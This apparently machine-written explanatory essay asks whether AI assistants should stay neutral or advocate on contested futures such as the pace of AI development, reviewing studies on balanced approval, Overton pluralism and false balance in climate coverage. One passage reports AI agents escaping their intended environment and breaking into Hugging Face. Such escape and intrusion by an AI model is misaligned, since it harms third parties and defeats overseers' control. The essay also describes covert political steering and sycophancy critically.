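# Should an AI that helps people deliberate about contested futures stay neutral or advocate?

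## What does the question ask, and what could an assistant do?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People use them to write, program and look things up, and also to think through unsettled questions, such as how fast companies should develop AI, how a country should power its economy, and how a society should share work and income if machines do more of the work. Each of these questions concerns a contested future, meaning one where informed people disagree about what will happen, what would be good, or both.

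An assistant that takes up such a question can stay neutral, which means not favouring one side, or advocate, which means giving reasons meant to move the listener towards one position. Editors, teachers and the chairs of public meetings have long had to choose between the two, but the words are loose, and people who argue over whether AI should be neutral often mean different things.

### Full speed, a set pace, or a stop

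Suppose a user asks an assistant for help deciding whether AI development should go ahead at full speed, slow to a deliberate pace, or stop. The user has read some headlines and has no firm view. All three answers had prominent defenders in the second half of 2026.

The case for developing AI at full speed is that its benefits are large and will arrive sooner if nobody holds the work back, that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down, and that ordinary law can deal with harm when it occurs. David Sacks, who built the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, comes closest to this position. He said fears about AI are "becoming a panic" in a September 2026 interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Sacks wants product liability to keep the companies in check and opposes requiring officials to approve models, according to Constantin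 (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. House Speaker Mike Johnson likewise opposed a moratorium and warned about China, as Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29*.

"Full speed" fits Sacks only loosely, though, because what he opposes is government setting the pace. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, Sacks answered that the leading companies could slow down without anyone's permission. In October he attacked a safety bill that Anthropic had drafted. The bill treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations as a frontier system, and Sacks argued that this threshold would eventually cover small start-ups, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

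The case for pacing AI development is that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and competition does not allow the time that care takes. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring (making AI systems pursue the intended goals, and checking that they do) well enough to keep scaling up its models at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. But he wants a law to slow development. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and it would make a company wait, at first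 for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Many people would also put the July open letter "Pacing the Frontier" under this heading. Its signatories, employees of the leading AI companies, wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signatories and stresses that they asked for the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now, so someone who favours full speed today could have signed the letter.

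The case for stopping AI development rests on how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The United States should therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international deal. If the talks fail because China's leaders are set on racing, Lifland would have development resume as slowly as the race permits. In a broader campaign, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a letter in 2025 calling for a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), with over 50,000 signatories, according to the AI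 Safety Newsletter.

### What the three camps disagree about

The camps disagree about several things within the user's one question, including forecasts, values, feasibility, and who gains or loses. An assistant that treats these disagreements alike will handle some of them badly.

Forecasts are claims about the world, so evidence bears on them. Lifland, for example, doubts that researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe. Evidence also bears on what particular measures would do. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 60-to-90-day waiting period from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has also put off one training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails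 in new essay*). Lifland puts the delay at six weeks and estimates that it sets dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days. An assistant can report such estimates, tell the user that they come from one group's model with very wide uncertainty, and indicate which way the rest of the evidence points.

Questions about values are different, because running a model or looking something up won't settle them. Two examples are how large a risk of catastrophe is worth taking for earlier cures, and whether a company may impose even a small risk on people who never agreed to it. An assistant can state each position on such questions in terms its holders would accept, work out what follows from it, and ask the user which ones they share.

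Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long safety will take and whether China would go along, though they look like a moderate and a radical who care about safety to different degrees. Both want the risk to be very small, and Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. An assistant that told the user "it depends how much you value safety" would sound even-handed but would mistake a disagreement about forecasts for one about values.

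Past events give some evidence about whether a pause in AI development is feasible. Fortune reported that export controls had taken two Anthropic models out of service for several weeks, and that officials' concerns had made OpenAI split the release of another model into restricted tiers. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These cases suggest that a government can hold back a product and a company can hold back its own work, but they are little evidence that rivals in two countries can hold each other back, which is much harder. Feasibility also depends on what people believe. If enough voters and officials hear that a pause is impossible, fewer of them will work for one, and it becomes less feasible. It is therefore better for an assistant to state the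 conditions ("a pause would need China's agreement and some way to verify it") than to answer with a flat yes or no.

Debates about large questions also tend to neglect who gains and who loses. Saunders observed that while Washington argued in September about human survival, the AI bill due for a House vote that week concerned who pays for an electrical substation. Sacks's complaint about the 10²⁵ line raises the same issue, because wherever Congress draws the line, some firms will bear the cost of compliance and others will escape it. An assistant can trace much of this as fact. It can also tell the user which of the people it cites stand to profit, including, on this question, the assistant's own maker.

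### From silence to steering

An assistant could respond in at least seven ways. The sample answers below back different sides because only the assistant's conduct matters here.

| Conduct | Sample answer |
| --- | --- |
| Decline | "I don't discuss what governments should do about AI development." |
| List the positions | "Some people want no government brake on AI, some want a legally enforced slower pace, and some want a halt while countries negotiate." |
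| List the positions with the weight of evidence | "Those are the three main positions; one model suggests that the proposed waiting period would buy only about two months, but that estimate is very uncertain." |
| Give an assessment when asked | "Since you ask, I find the case for pacing somewhat the strongest, and good evidence that a treaty with China is within reach would move me towards a halt." |
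| Volunteer an assessment | "You only asked what the options are, but I would add that a halt looks to me the safest." |
| Argue for a side openly | "I think a government brake would be a mistake, and I am going to try to persuade you of that." |
| Steer covertly | "Responsible experts now favour measured pacing, though a few activists still demand drastic steps." |

An "assessment" here means a model's verdict on which position has better support. The term leaves open whether the model holds opinions as a person does.

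The last two rows differ in whether the user can see the steering. The open advocate pushes harder, but the user can see the push and discount it. The covert answer reads like a report, but its adjectives ("responsible", "measured", "drastic") favour one side. Covert steering can also push different users in different directions. The essay *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes a user who presses a chatbot to tell them what they, specifically, should think about a disputed medical policy. The chatbot could quietly personalise its answer, inferring the user's politics from earlier conversations and giving the best case for what the user already believes. It could offer a menu from which the user picks a declared point of view for the next answer. It could also refuse, but according to the essay, this is unlikely to last, because users dislike refusals and developers build models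 to be helpful.

Assistants already do more than list positions. Just before the November 2026 US midterm elections, McQue reported that chatbots were recommending candidates to voters and getting facts about voting wrong (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026).

None of the seven rows covers the user who types "write the case for stopping AI development". This user has asked for a one-sided essay, perhaps to prepare for a debate or to test their own view, and knows that it is one-sided. The same essay in reply to "what should happen with AI?" would be advocacy by default, because the assistant would have chosen the side, and the user might well take it for a summary.

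Federal guidance in the United States draws roughly this line. As *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* quotes it, developers are not to deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user has prompted those judgments or they are "otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The second exception is broader than the first, because it seems to allow a slant that nobody asked for if the user could easily find out about it.

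Some difficulties remain even when a user asks for advocacy. If the user posts the essay online, its readers will not have asked for a one-sided case. And a user who requests the case for stopping, and two questions later asks how likely a treaty with China is, presumably wants a straight forecast rather than more advocacy.

### Neutral in aim, in presentation, or in effect

Suppose the developer announces that the assistant is neutral on the pace of AI. This could mean neutrality of aim, where the developer did not set out to favour any side and nothing in the assistant's instructions favours one. It could mean neutrality of presentation, where the answers give the three positions comparable room, care and wording. Or it could mean neutrality of effect, where people who use the assistant do not, on the whole, end up closer to one side than they began.

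A developer with no political purpose can still produce a slanted model, because the model has picked up the slant from the text it learned from. A model can also have an effect that nobody intended. Slachmuijlder (2025), in *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, mentions a study in which conversation with language models shifted voting intentions towards Joe Biden, although nobody had explicitly designed the models to do that.

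Even a perfectly fair presentation will usually shift a group's overall opinion. Suppose a hundred users, most of whom have read only arguments for a halt, all receive the same fair account of the three positions. Some will read a good argument for pacing for the first time and change their minds. Hardly anyone will move the other way, because most already knew the case for a halt.

A developer may not be able to remove the shift honestly. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence whose work Slachmuijlder discusses, argues that a machine built to have no influence on beliefs would have to lie, because it would need to withhold or distort whatever might change a user's mind. Stray adds that if one side has better facts and arguments, they ought to persuade. This is a strong objection to making zero effect the goal, but effects are still worth measuring,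 because a large shift that the arguments can't explain suggests that something in the presentation is influencing users.

Each sense also requires different evidence. The developer's instructions and training methods are evidence of aim. A reader can judge presentation by reading enough of the answers. Measuring effect requires comparing what people believe before and after using the assistant.

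### Why a columnist may do what an assistant perhaps should not

Newspaper columnists argue for a side every week, and hardly anyone thinks it improper. They sign their names, readers know they are reading opinion, and everyone sees the same text, so opponents can reply the next day. A country also has many columnists, whose leanings partly cancel out.

An assistant's answers lack most of this. One system answers very many people, so a slight lean in its default answer (what it says when nobody has told it which stance to take) recurs across conversations and does not cancel out. The conversations are private, so opponents cannot read and rebut them. The system can also adapt to each user. It could press the argument about China on one and the argument about jobs on another, leaving critics no single text to examine. However, users can interrupt an assistant to ask for the other side's best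 reply, which a columnist's readers cannot do, and they seem to value this. In the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), the chance to ask follow-up questions ranked first among the things people like about chatbots as a source of news, at 42%.

The number of people affected depends on which uses one counts. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 US adults in October 2026, and *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. In a country of some 265 million adults, that is about 21 million people. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) puts the figure at 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older ones. It also reports that, of those who used chatbots in this way, 76% looked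 for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had met elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That 40% would be around eight million people, give or take a million or so, since only 427 respondents answered that part.

Broader survey questions produce higher numbers. In February 2026, 13% of US adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they used chatbots to get news. Across the 48 markets in the Reuters Institute's survey, the share was 10%, up from 7% a year earlier, and 16% among people under 35. The share did not rise in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. In Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* (2025), 53% of respondents said they never used such models to inform themselves about politics, so nearly half did so at least occasionally.

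Some people also get AI answers without going to a chatbot. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, but 62% expected to use Google Search, which often places an AI-written summary above its results. All these surveys were about elections, politics or news. Someone who asks an assistant whether AI development should slow down may not think of that as any of the three, so the number of people who ask these systems about contested futures could be much larger than the figures suggest.

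## Can one answer be fair to people who disagree?

An assistant could try to give the same fair answer to supporters of full speed, pacing and a halt. Whether such an answer exists depends on what fairness requires. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* that no AI system can be fully neutral between political viewpoints, and that people would not always want one to be.

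### Why full neutrality is out of reach

Fisher and colleagues' theoretical argument has several steps, some much stronger than others. One is that neutrality itself rests on values. An assistant that calmly sets out opposing views treats tolerance and civility as good, and anyone who thinks one of those views deserves no hearing will object. This is true, but those values are mostly not the ones in dispute. Supporters of a halt and of full speed can both accept tolerance, and an assistant that practises it favours neither. Fisher and colleagues concede something close to this when they discuss alternative views, saying that a limited neutrality may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance.

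The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is also a position. Iwasa (2010) illustrates this in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* with a state that must supply some good. Citizen A wants it supplied to degree −4 and citizen B to degree 6, so the state can stay equally far from both by supplying 1. If citizen C then arrives wanting exactly 1, supplying 1 gives C everything, and no other level is equally far from all three. In the dispute over AI development, pacing is roughly C's position, so an assistant that recommends it as the sensible compromise takes Amodei's side. But Iwasa's state has to choose one level, whereas an assistant can describe all three positions. The argument therefore rules out a neutral recommendation much more clearly than a neutral description.

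Fisher and colleagues argue that staying silent isn't neutral either, because doing nothing favours the stronger side. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz discussed a father whose two children each ask him to back them in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child wins. An assistant that declines to discuss AI policy likewise leaves the user with whichever case has had the most publicity. But Raz used the example to show that the father can be neutral and still be unfair to the weaker child. Read that way, the example gives a reason not to want neutrality but doesn't show that neutrality is impossible.

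The remaining steps are weaker. Nobody can foresee all the consequences of an answer or be certain of a developer's intentions, but this only makes neutrality hard to verify, and a study can still estimate average effects. Models also learn from biased text and human ratings, and their output is partly random, so a model that is balanced on average can still slant a particular answer. These are good reasons to doubt that any current system is perfectly neutral, but the degree of slant still matters.

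Fisher and colleagues agree. They quote Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and conclude that developers should approximate it.

On Iwasa's reading, Raz held that a state cannot achieve or even approximate neutrality between ideas of the good life. In Raz's example, Uruguay has no dealings with either side in the war between Somalia and Ethiopia, but could sell both countries a useful commodity that only one of them lacks. Starting to sell it during the war would break neutrality as people ordinarily understand it. But if withholding help counts as hindering, not selling it would break neutrality too. Whether Uruguay stays neutral depends on the baseline, and Raz saw no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another.

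The two claims are compatible. A person or system can depart more or less from a given baseline, but there is no neutral way to choose the baseline. So when a developer calls an assistant "fairly neutral", users learn little unless they know what the developer is measuring. It could be equal word counts for each side, equal approval from each side, or space in proportion to the evidence, and these can conflict.

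Fisher and colleagues give reasons for and against neutrality. It respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, and it suits products for the general public and questions on which nobody can be sure who is right. But many people prefer a system that shares their views, some will see neutrality as censorship, and an answer that covers everything can overwhelm its reader. Information may also be worse on one side than on the other, in which case treating the sides alike can mean repeating misinformation. The first two drawbacks concern what users like, but the last affects the quality of the answer, which makes it the most serious for an assistant that people use to think.

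### Eight approximations and what they cost

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a system's behaviour as a whole, and one to all the systems on the market together.

| Technique | What happens | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users lose information they may need, and refusing only one side's questions is itself a slant |
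| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | Users get confused, and stating a current budget figure can look like endorsing it |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Somebody must decide what is reasonable, answers grow long, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | The model labels its answer as slanted | The slanted content can still do harm |
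| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users, and comparable topics, alike | Answers ignore personal circumstances, and they can all share one slant |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | Users hear their existing beliefs repeated |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | Users who know about a bias can still be swayed by it |
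| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different leanings compete | Users must sort out contradictory answers, and most current models lean the same way |

Some of these are neutral only in a loose sense. Under reflective neutrality, an assistant would tell a supporter of a halt that a halt is wise and tell an opponent the reverse. It would treat the two users equally, but most people would call that flattery. Output transparency discloses a slant without removing it, so it helps only to the extent that users can correct for the slant.

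The right technique also depends on the question. Someone who asks where to vote needs an address, not several perspectives. When Fisher and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, they found mistakes in both directions. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so on about 21% of political opinion questions, where the researchers wanted several viewpoints. OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also presented several viewpoints on 68.8% of questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. These figures are rough, because the researchers chose the desired behaviour themselves and had GPT-4o label the answers. In a small human check, agreement was 75%.

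Reasonable pluralism comes closest of the eight to providing one answer for everyone. But it doesn't specify how much to say for each view or how to word it, and it gives the developer no way to tell whether an answer has succeeded.

### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) suggests testing whether an answer is fair by asking the people who disagree. As many people as possible on each side of a debate should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on every side. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. Users may still change their minds after reading such an answer. In Raz's terms, the baseline is each side's own judgment of the answer.

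Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned this into a formula and tested it. For a question x and a possible answer y, s₁ is the approval y gets from people on one side of the issue and s₂ is the approval it gets from people on the other, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Selecting an answer then takes two steps.

1. Discard every answer that some other answer beats, where "beats" means that it gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier. From any of them, one can please one side more only by pleasing the other side less.
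2. Among the answers on the frontier, choose the one with the smallest gap between the sides, |s₁ − s₂|.

Without the first step, a refusal that annoyed everyone equally would count as perfectly neutral. Without the second, an answer that argued for only one side could also qualify, because that side might like no other answer as much.

In the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote one balanced answer, one in the voice of conservatives and one in the voice of liberals. The researchers also collected default answers from GPT-5.4 and other models, including xAI's Grok.

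| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Conservative-voiced | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Liberal-voiced | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The first step eliminates Grok's default because the balanced answer scores higher with both sides. The other four stay in. GPT's default, for example, stays in because it scores slightly higher than the balanced answer among liberals, though lower among conservatives. The second step selects the balanced answer because it has the smallest gap. Replacing GPT's default with it would raise approval by 0.08 among conservatives and lower it by 0.03 among liberals.

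The study made the selection separately for each issue, which matters because averages can hide leans on individual issues. Grok's default leaned liberal on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and conservative on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. These leans offset each other in the average, so Grok's default looks even-handed in the table, but a user who asks about only one of these issues still gets an answer that leans one way.

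In theory, only one answer can be selected. If wording can vary so finely that the frontier is an unbroken line, and some answers on it favour one side and some the other, then exactly one answer on the line has equal approval from both sides. Minimising the difference between the two scores, minimising their ratio and maximising the lower score all lead to that answer. A real study tests only a handful of answers, so these measures could give different results, but Stray and colleagues found that they selected nearly the same answers.

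Stray and colleagues draw on several traditions to justify treating equal approval as neutrality. John Stuart Mill argued that people should meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form", which favours an answer that makes a strong case for each side. Jürgen Habermas held that citizens should take part in politics on an equal footing. John Rawls proposed choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's place in society, so that nobody can tailor the rules to their advantage. Somebody who didn't know which side they would be on could well choose equal approval.

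But the appeal to Rawls supports equal approval only if the person behind the veil cares most about whoever comes off worst, as Rawls did. Otherwise, if one side has nine times as many members as the other, that person might prefer an answer that pleases the larger side more, since they would probably belong to it.

The most convincing argument for neutrality comes from mediation. A mediator stays neutral to keep the trust of both parties, and Stray and colleagues think neutrality in AI has the same purpose. They would rather have one source of information that everyone trusts than a separate source for each camp. Unlike the philosophical arguments, this one explains why we should measure approval. But it also makes neutrality only one possible way to earn trust. The researchers note that mediators with close ties to a conflict sometimes succeed, and they accept that there are good arguments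 for AI designed for advocacy. They claim that a society needs some AI models that people on all sides trust, and that other models can be partisan.

The example of the father and his two children also raises a problem about power. If one side starts out much weaker, treating both equally may preserve the imbalance. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a smaller side more weight per person, that openly favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often dispute which side is weaker. The last two replies are reasonable, but the first assumes that small groups are weak, and some are not. If the heads of AI companies formed one side of a dispute with the public, equal approval would give each of them far more weight than an ordinary citizen.

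### Testing the idea on 7,434 Americans

Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that depend on values and divide US opinion, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Two of them, a tax on companies' carbon emissions and a universal basic income of about $1,000 a month, also concern the future economy. The researchers used a standard survey question to define the two sides of each issue, so a person could be on the liberal side of one issue and the conservative side of another. Most participants gave mixed answers.

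The researchers lightly edited Reddit posts to make the questions for the models. Each issue had ten questions, ranging from neutral ("What are your opinions on gun control?") to strongly charged for or against. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each gave default answers to all 200 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced one, bringing the total to 1,600 answers. A balanced answer had a short opening, one paragraph for each side, equal in length, and a closing that described the trade-offs without choosing. The researchers varied which side came first and aimed to keep all answers to about 150 words.

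The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each issue, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair", from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (1), where 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing and 0.75 means agreeing. A score of 0.69 means that the average rating was a little below "agree", not that 69% of people approved.

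On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on school vouchers and hate speech reached 0.70 with both, while those on abortion and healthcare scored lower. Balanced answers were on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and were selected for 12. For the other eight, a default answer from GPT, Gemini or Claude was selected. On average, all the defaults except Grok's scored higher with liberals, and GPT's had the largest gap. But on vouchers and hate speech, most defaults scored higher with conservatives.

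On average, people's approval was under 10% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took their own side, falling from 0.74 to 0.68 for conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 for liberals. A company that made its assistant balanced would probably not lose many users over it, particularly since people who approved of an answer also tended to say they would use the AI again. However, participants rated single answers to other people's questions. The study did not test whether someone who asks for advice every day would stay with a balanced assistant when a flattering one is available.

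Ratings of fairness fell by 2% at most when an answer went from taking the reader's side to being balanced. In other words, people found a one-sided answer about as fair as a balanced one, so long as it took their side. A developer who surveys mostly like-minded users will therefore learn little from their ratings about whether an answer is fair to both sides.

Approval of the models' answers was lower when the question was angry or leading, most clearly for default answers. People often ask about the future of AI this way ("why are we letting these companies gamble with our lives?"), so a test that used only polite survey wording would make models look better than they are. One possible cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In a separate test, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered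 fewer viewpoints once the user had revealed a belief.

### Counting perspectives instead of approval

Another way to judge an answer is to count the views in it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced the term "Overton pluralism" for when a model gives the whole spectrum of reasonable responses. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as acceptable in public debate. A response counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.

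Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure this in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. An answer's coverage is the number of viewpoints it represents divided by the number of viewpoints in the window, and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over many questions. On gun control, for example, they found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it, which would give this answer about 0.66.

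To find the viewpoints, Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,208 Americans to write their opinions on some of 60 questions and to vote on statements others wrote. People who voted alike formed a group. Participants also rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective, and a viewpoint counted as covered if its group rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. The models, from late 2024 and the first half of 2025, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the score to only 0.69.

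Looking neutral and covering many viewpoints seem to be different things. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between the two for the seven models that also appeared in a study of perceived political slant. With only seven models, this could easily be chance, but it is plausible that, as they suggest, a bland centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out minority views.

Overton pluralism handles many-sided disputes better than maximum equal approval does, since the six views on guns don't have to be sorted into two sides. But it gives little guidance on when to stop adding views. Stray and colleagues object that the OvertonScore always improves as an answer adds perspectives, whereas in practice another view makes the answer longer and may annoy people who hold the others.

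That is true of the definition, but it may not be true of the ratings. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated version of the benchmark, in which a model predicts how well represented each person would feel. Under the original wording, an answer that took one stance often scored higher than an answer that presented several. The paper therefore changed the wording to ask whether a perspective was included among others. A person can find their view in an answer and still not feel represented, so some of the low scores may come from readers who wanted more of their view.

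A model can also inflate a count of views by splitting one position into three paraphrases or inventing views that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends removing duplicates and checking that people support or would defend each view.

### What approval leaves out

Approval is not a reliable measure of truth. In an invented example, two answers about the proposed waiting period for AI companies are identical, except that one includes an accurate estimate that weakens the case for it. Supporters and opponents both give the answer without the estimate 0.68. When the estimate is included, supporters give 0.60 and opponents 0.74. Neither answer beats the other, so both are on the frontier, and the rule selects the less informative one because its gap is smaller. This can lead to false balance, where equal treatment makes a matter look more open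 than the evidence leaves it. A developer who trained a model on approval scores would risk making this a habit.

Stray and colleagues expect the opposite. People will object to misleading arguments from the other side, so an answer that both sides approve of should tend to be accurate. They also suspect that most disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. The first argument is somewhat convincing where each side knows the other's weak spots, as on abortion or guns. It is much weaker where neither side can check the claim, and hardly anyone can check a model of how fast AI research will become automated. Both sides might also approve of an answer because they share the same error. The researchers leave this question for future work. *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025) set out an earlier plan to include factual questions and measure people's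 opinions before and after they read an answer, but the published study kept to issues of value and asked for opinions only once.

Some people don't want the other side mentioned at all. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one on their own side, and on moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Stray and colleagues attribute the large drops to this attitude, since each side always got one paragraph. That attitude may explain most of the drop, but paragraphs of equal length can contain arguments of unequal quality, and GPT-5.4 wrote all of them. If readers do object to any mention of the other side, no rewording will satisfy them, and the developer has to choose between keeping their approval and including the other side.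 Maximum equal approval favours including it, at least for any position that enough people hold.

Stray and colleagues suggest a method that represents a population with k positions and guarantees a place to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With three positions and a thousand people, a group would need 334 members to qualify. The researchers say the method represents people, not ideas. That is reasonable for questions of value, where nobody's standing depends on expertise, but it works less well for contested futures. Most people have no settled view on whether a treaty with China could be verified, and the most useful analysis may come from a few dozen specialists, who would be too few to reach the threshold.

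Having more than two sides also complicates the arithmetic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one answer scores 0.75 with supporters of full speed, 0.70 with supporters of pacing and 0.60 with supporters of a halt, while another scores 0.59, 0.59 and 0.61. Neither answer is better for all three camps, since supporters of a halt slightly prefer the second. A rule that minimises the gap between the highest and lowest scores selects the second answer, even though it leaves two camps much less satisfied and raises the third's score by only 0.01. A rule that maximises the lowest score selects the first. These rules agree when there are two sides and an unbroken frontier, but with three sides the frontier is a surface, and the simple argument for a single crossing no longer applies. Stray and colleagues say that their definition extends to more sides with a suitable choice of rule. Maximising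 the lowest score seems better, because it never gives up a large gain for two camps to close a gap that hurts nobody.

For contested futures, the study's largest gap is that it did not measure whether forecasts were accurate. Whether to favour a basic income, one of the issues it covered, depends partly on how many people would stop working, but participants rated only how the answers struck them. All three camps could approve of a forecast that proves badly mistaken. An assistant could use equal approval to choose how it describes what each camp values, and still report the best available estimate of what a waiting period would achieve, even if one camp dislikes the number.

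## When does giving both sides equal room mislead?

Journalists had to choose between satisfying both sides and reporting the best estimate long before AI developers did. They usually chose balance, which means giving each side of a dispute comparable room and care. Balance works well on some questions and badly on others, and much of the research on its failures concerns climate change.

### Why reporters quote both sides

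As journalism became a profession, objectivity and balance set it apart from the openly partisan press (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021, *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*). The media scholar Robert Entman wrote that balance requires reporters to present legitimate spokespeople for the conflicting sides and give them "roughly equal attention" (quoted in Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004, *Balance as bias*).

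Balance also saves reporters work. A reporter on a deadline rarely has the time or training to check a scientific claim, but can usually find somebody who disputes it. Dunwoody and Peters, whom Boykoff and Boykoff cite, therefore called balance "a surrogate for validity checks". An AI assistant has less excuse for skipping those checks, because it can read many papers before it answers.

Equal room is a sensible rule when people disagree about what is good, because no amount of checking would show that one side is right. Questions of fact have correct answers, which may not lie between the two sides, so equal room can produce false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a commentator who accepted that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but thought it fine for others to keep questioning it.

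Equal room can also favour one side because, as Boykoff and Boykoff point out, a new or complex idea takes longer to explain than a familiar one. In the dispute over AI, "China will overtake us" takes one short sentence, but explaining how two countries could verify a halt takes several paragraphs.

Lobbyists can exploit the rule too. If reporters always quote a dissenter, a lobby with weak evidence can get its view reported just by supplying one. In a draft plan leaked in 1998, industry opponents of climate policy proposed recruiting sympathetic scientists and training them in public relations. They wanted $600,000 for media relations and would have judged success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

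The press critic Jay Rosen objects to the attitude behind giving both sides equal room. He calls it the "view from nowhere", a phrase he took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Reporters with this attitude place themselves midway between two camps and treat their lack of a position as a reason to trust them. Rosen would rather they disclosed their standpoint and earned trust by showing how they reached their conclusions. His complaint is separate from false balance, because an assistant could weigh the evidence correctly while pretending to have no standpoint, and admitting its standpoint would not ensure that it weighed the evidence well.

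### Thirty years of climate coverage

Boykoff and Boykoff sampled 636 of the 3,543 news articles on global warming, excluding opinion pieces, that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 articles that dealt with causes, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Another 35.29% reported both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was the approach closest to scientists' own view. Most coverage in 1988 and 1989 had also emphasised the human contribution. Balanced accounts took over from 1990, once the subject was politically contested and newspapers regularly quoted a small group of sceptics, even though climate scientists were growing more confident.

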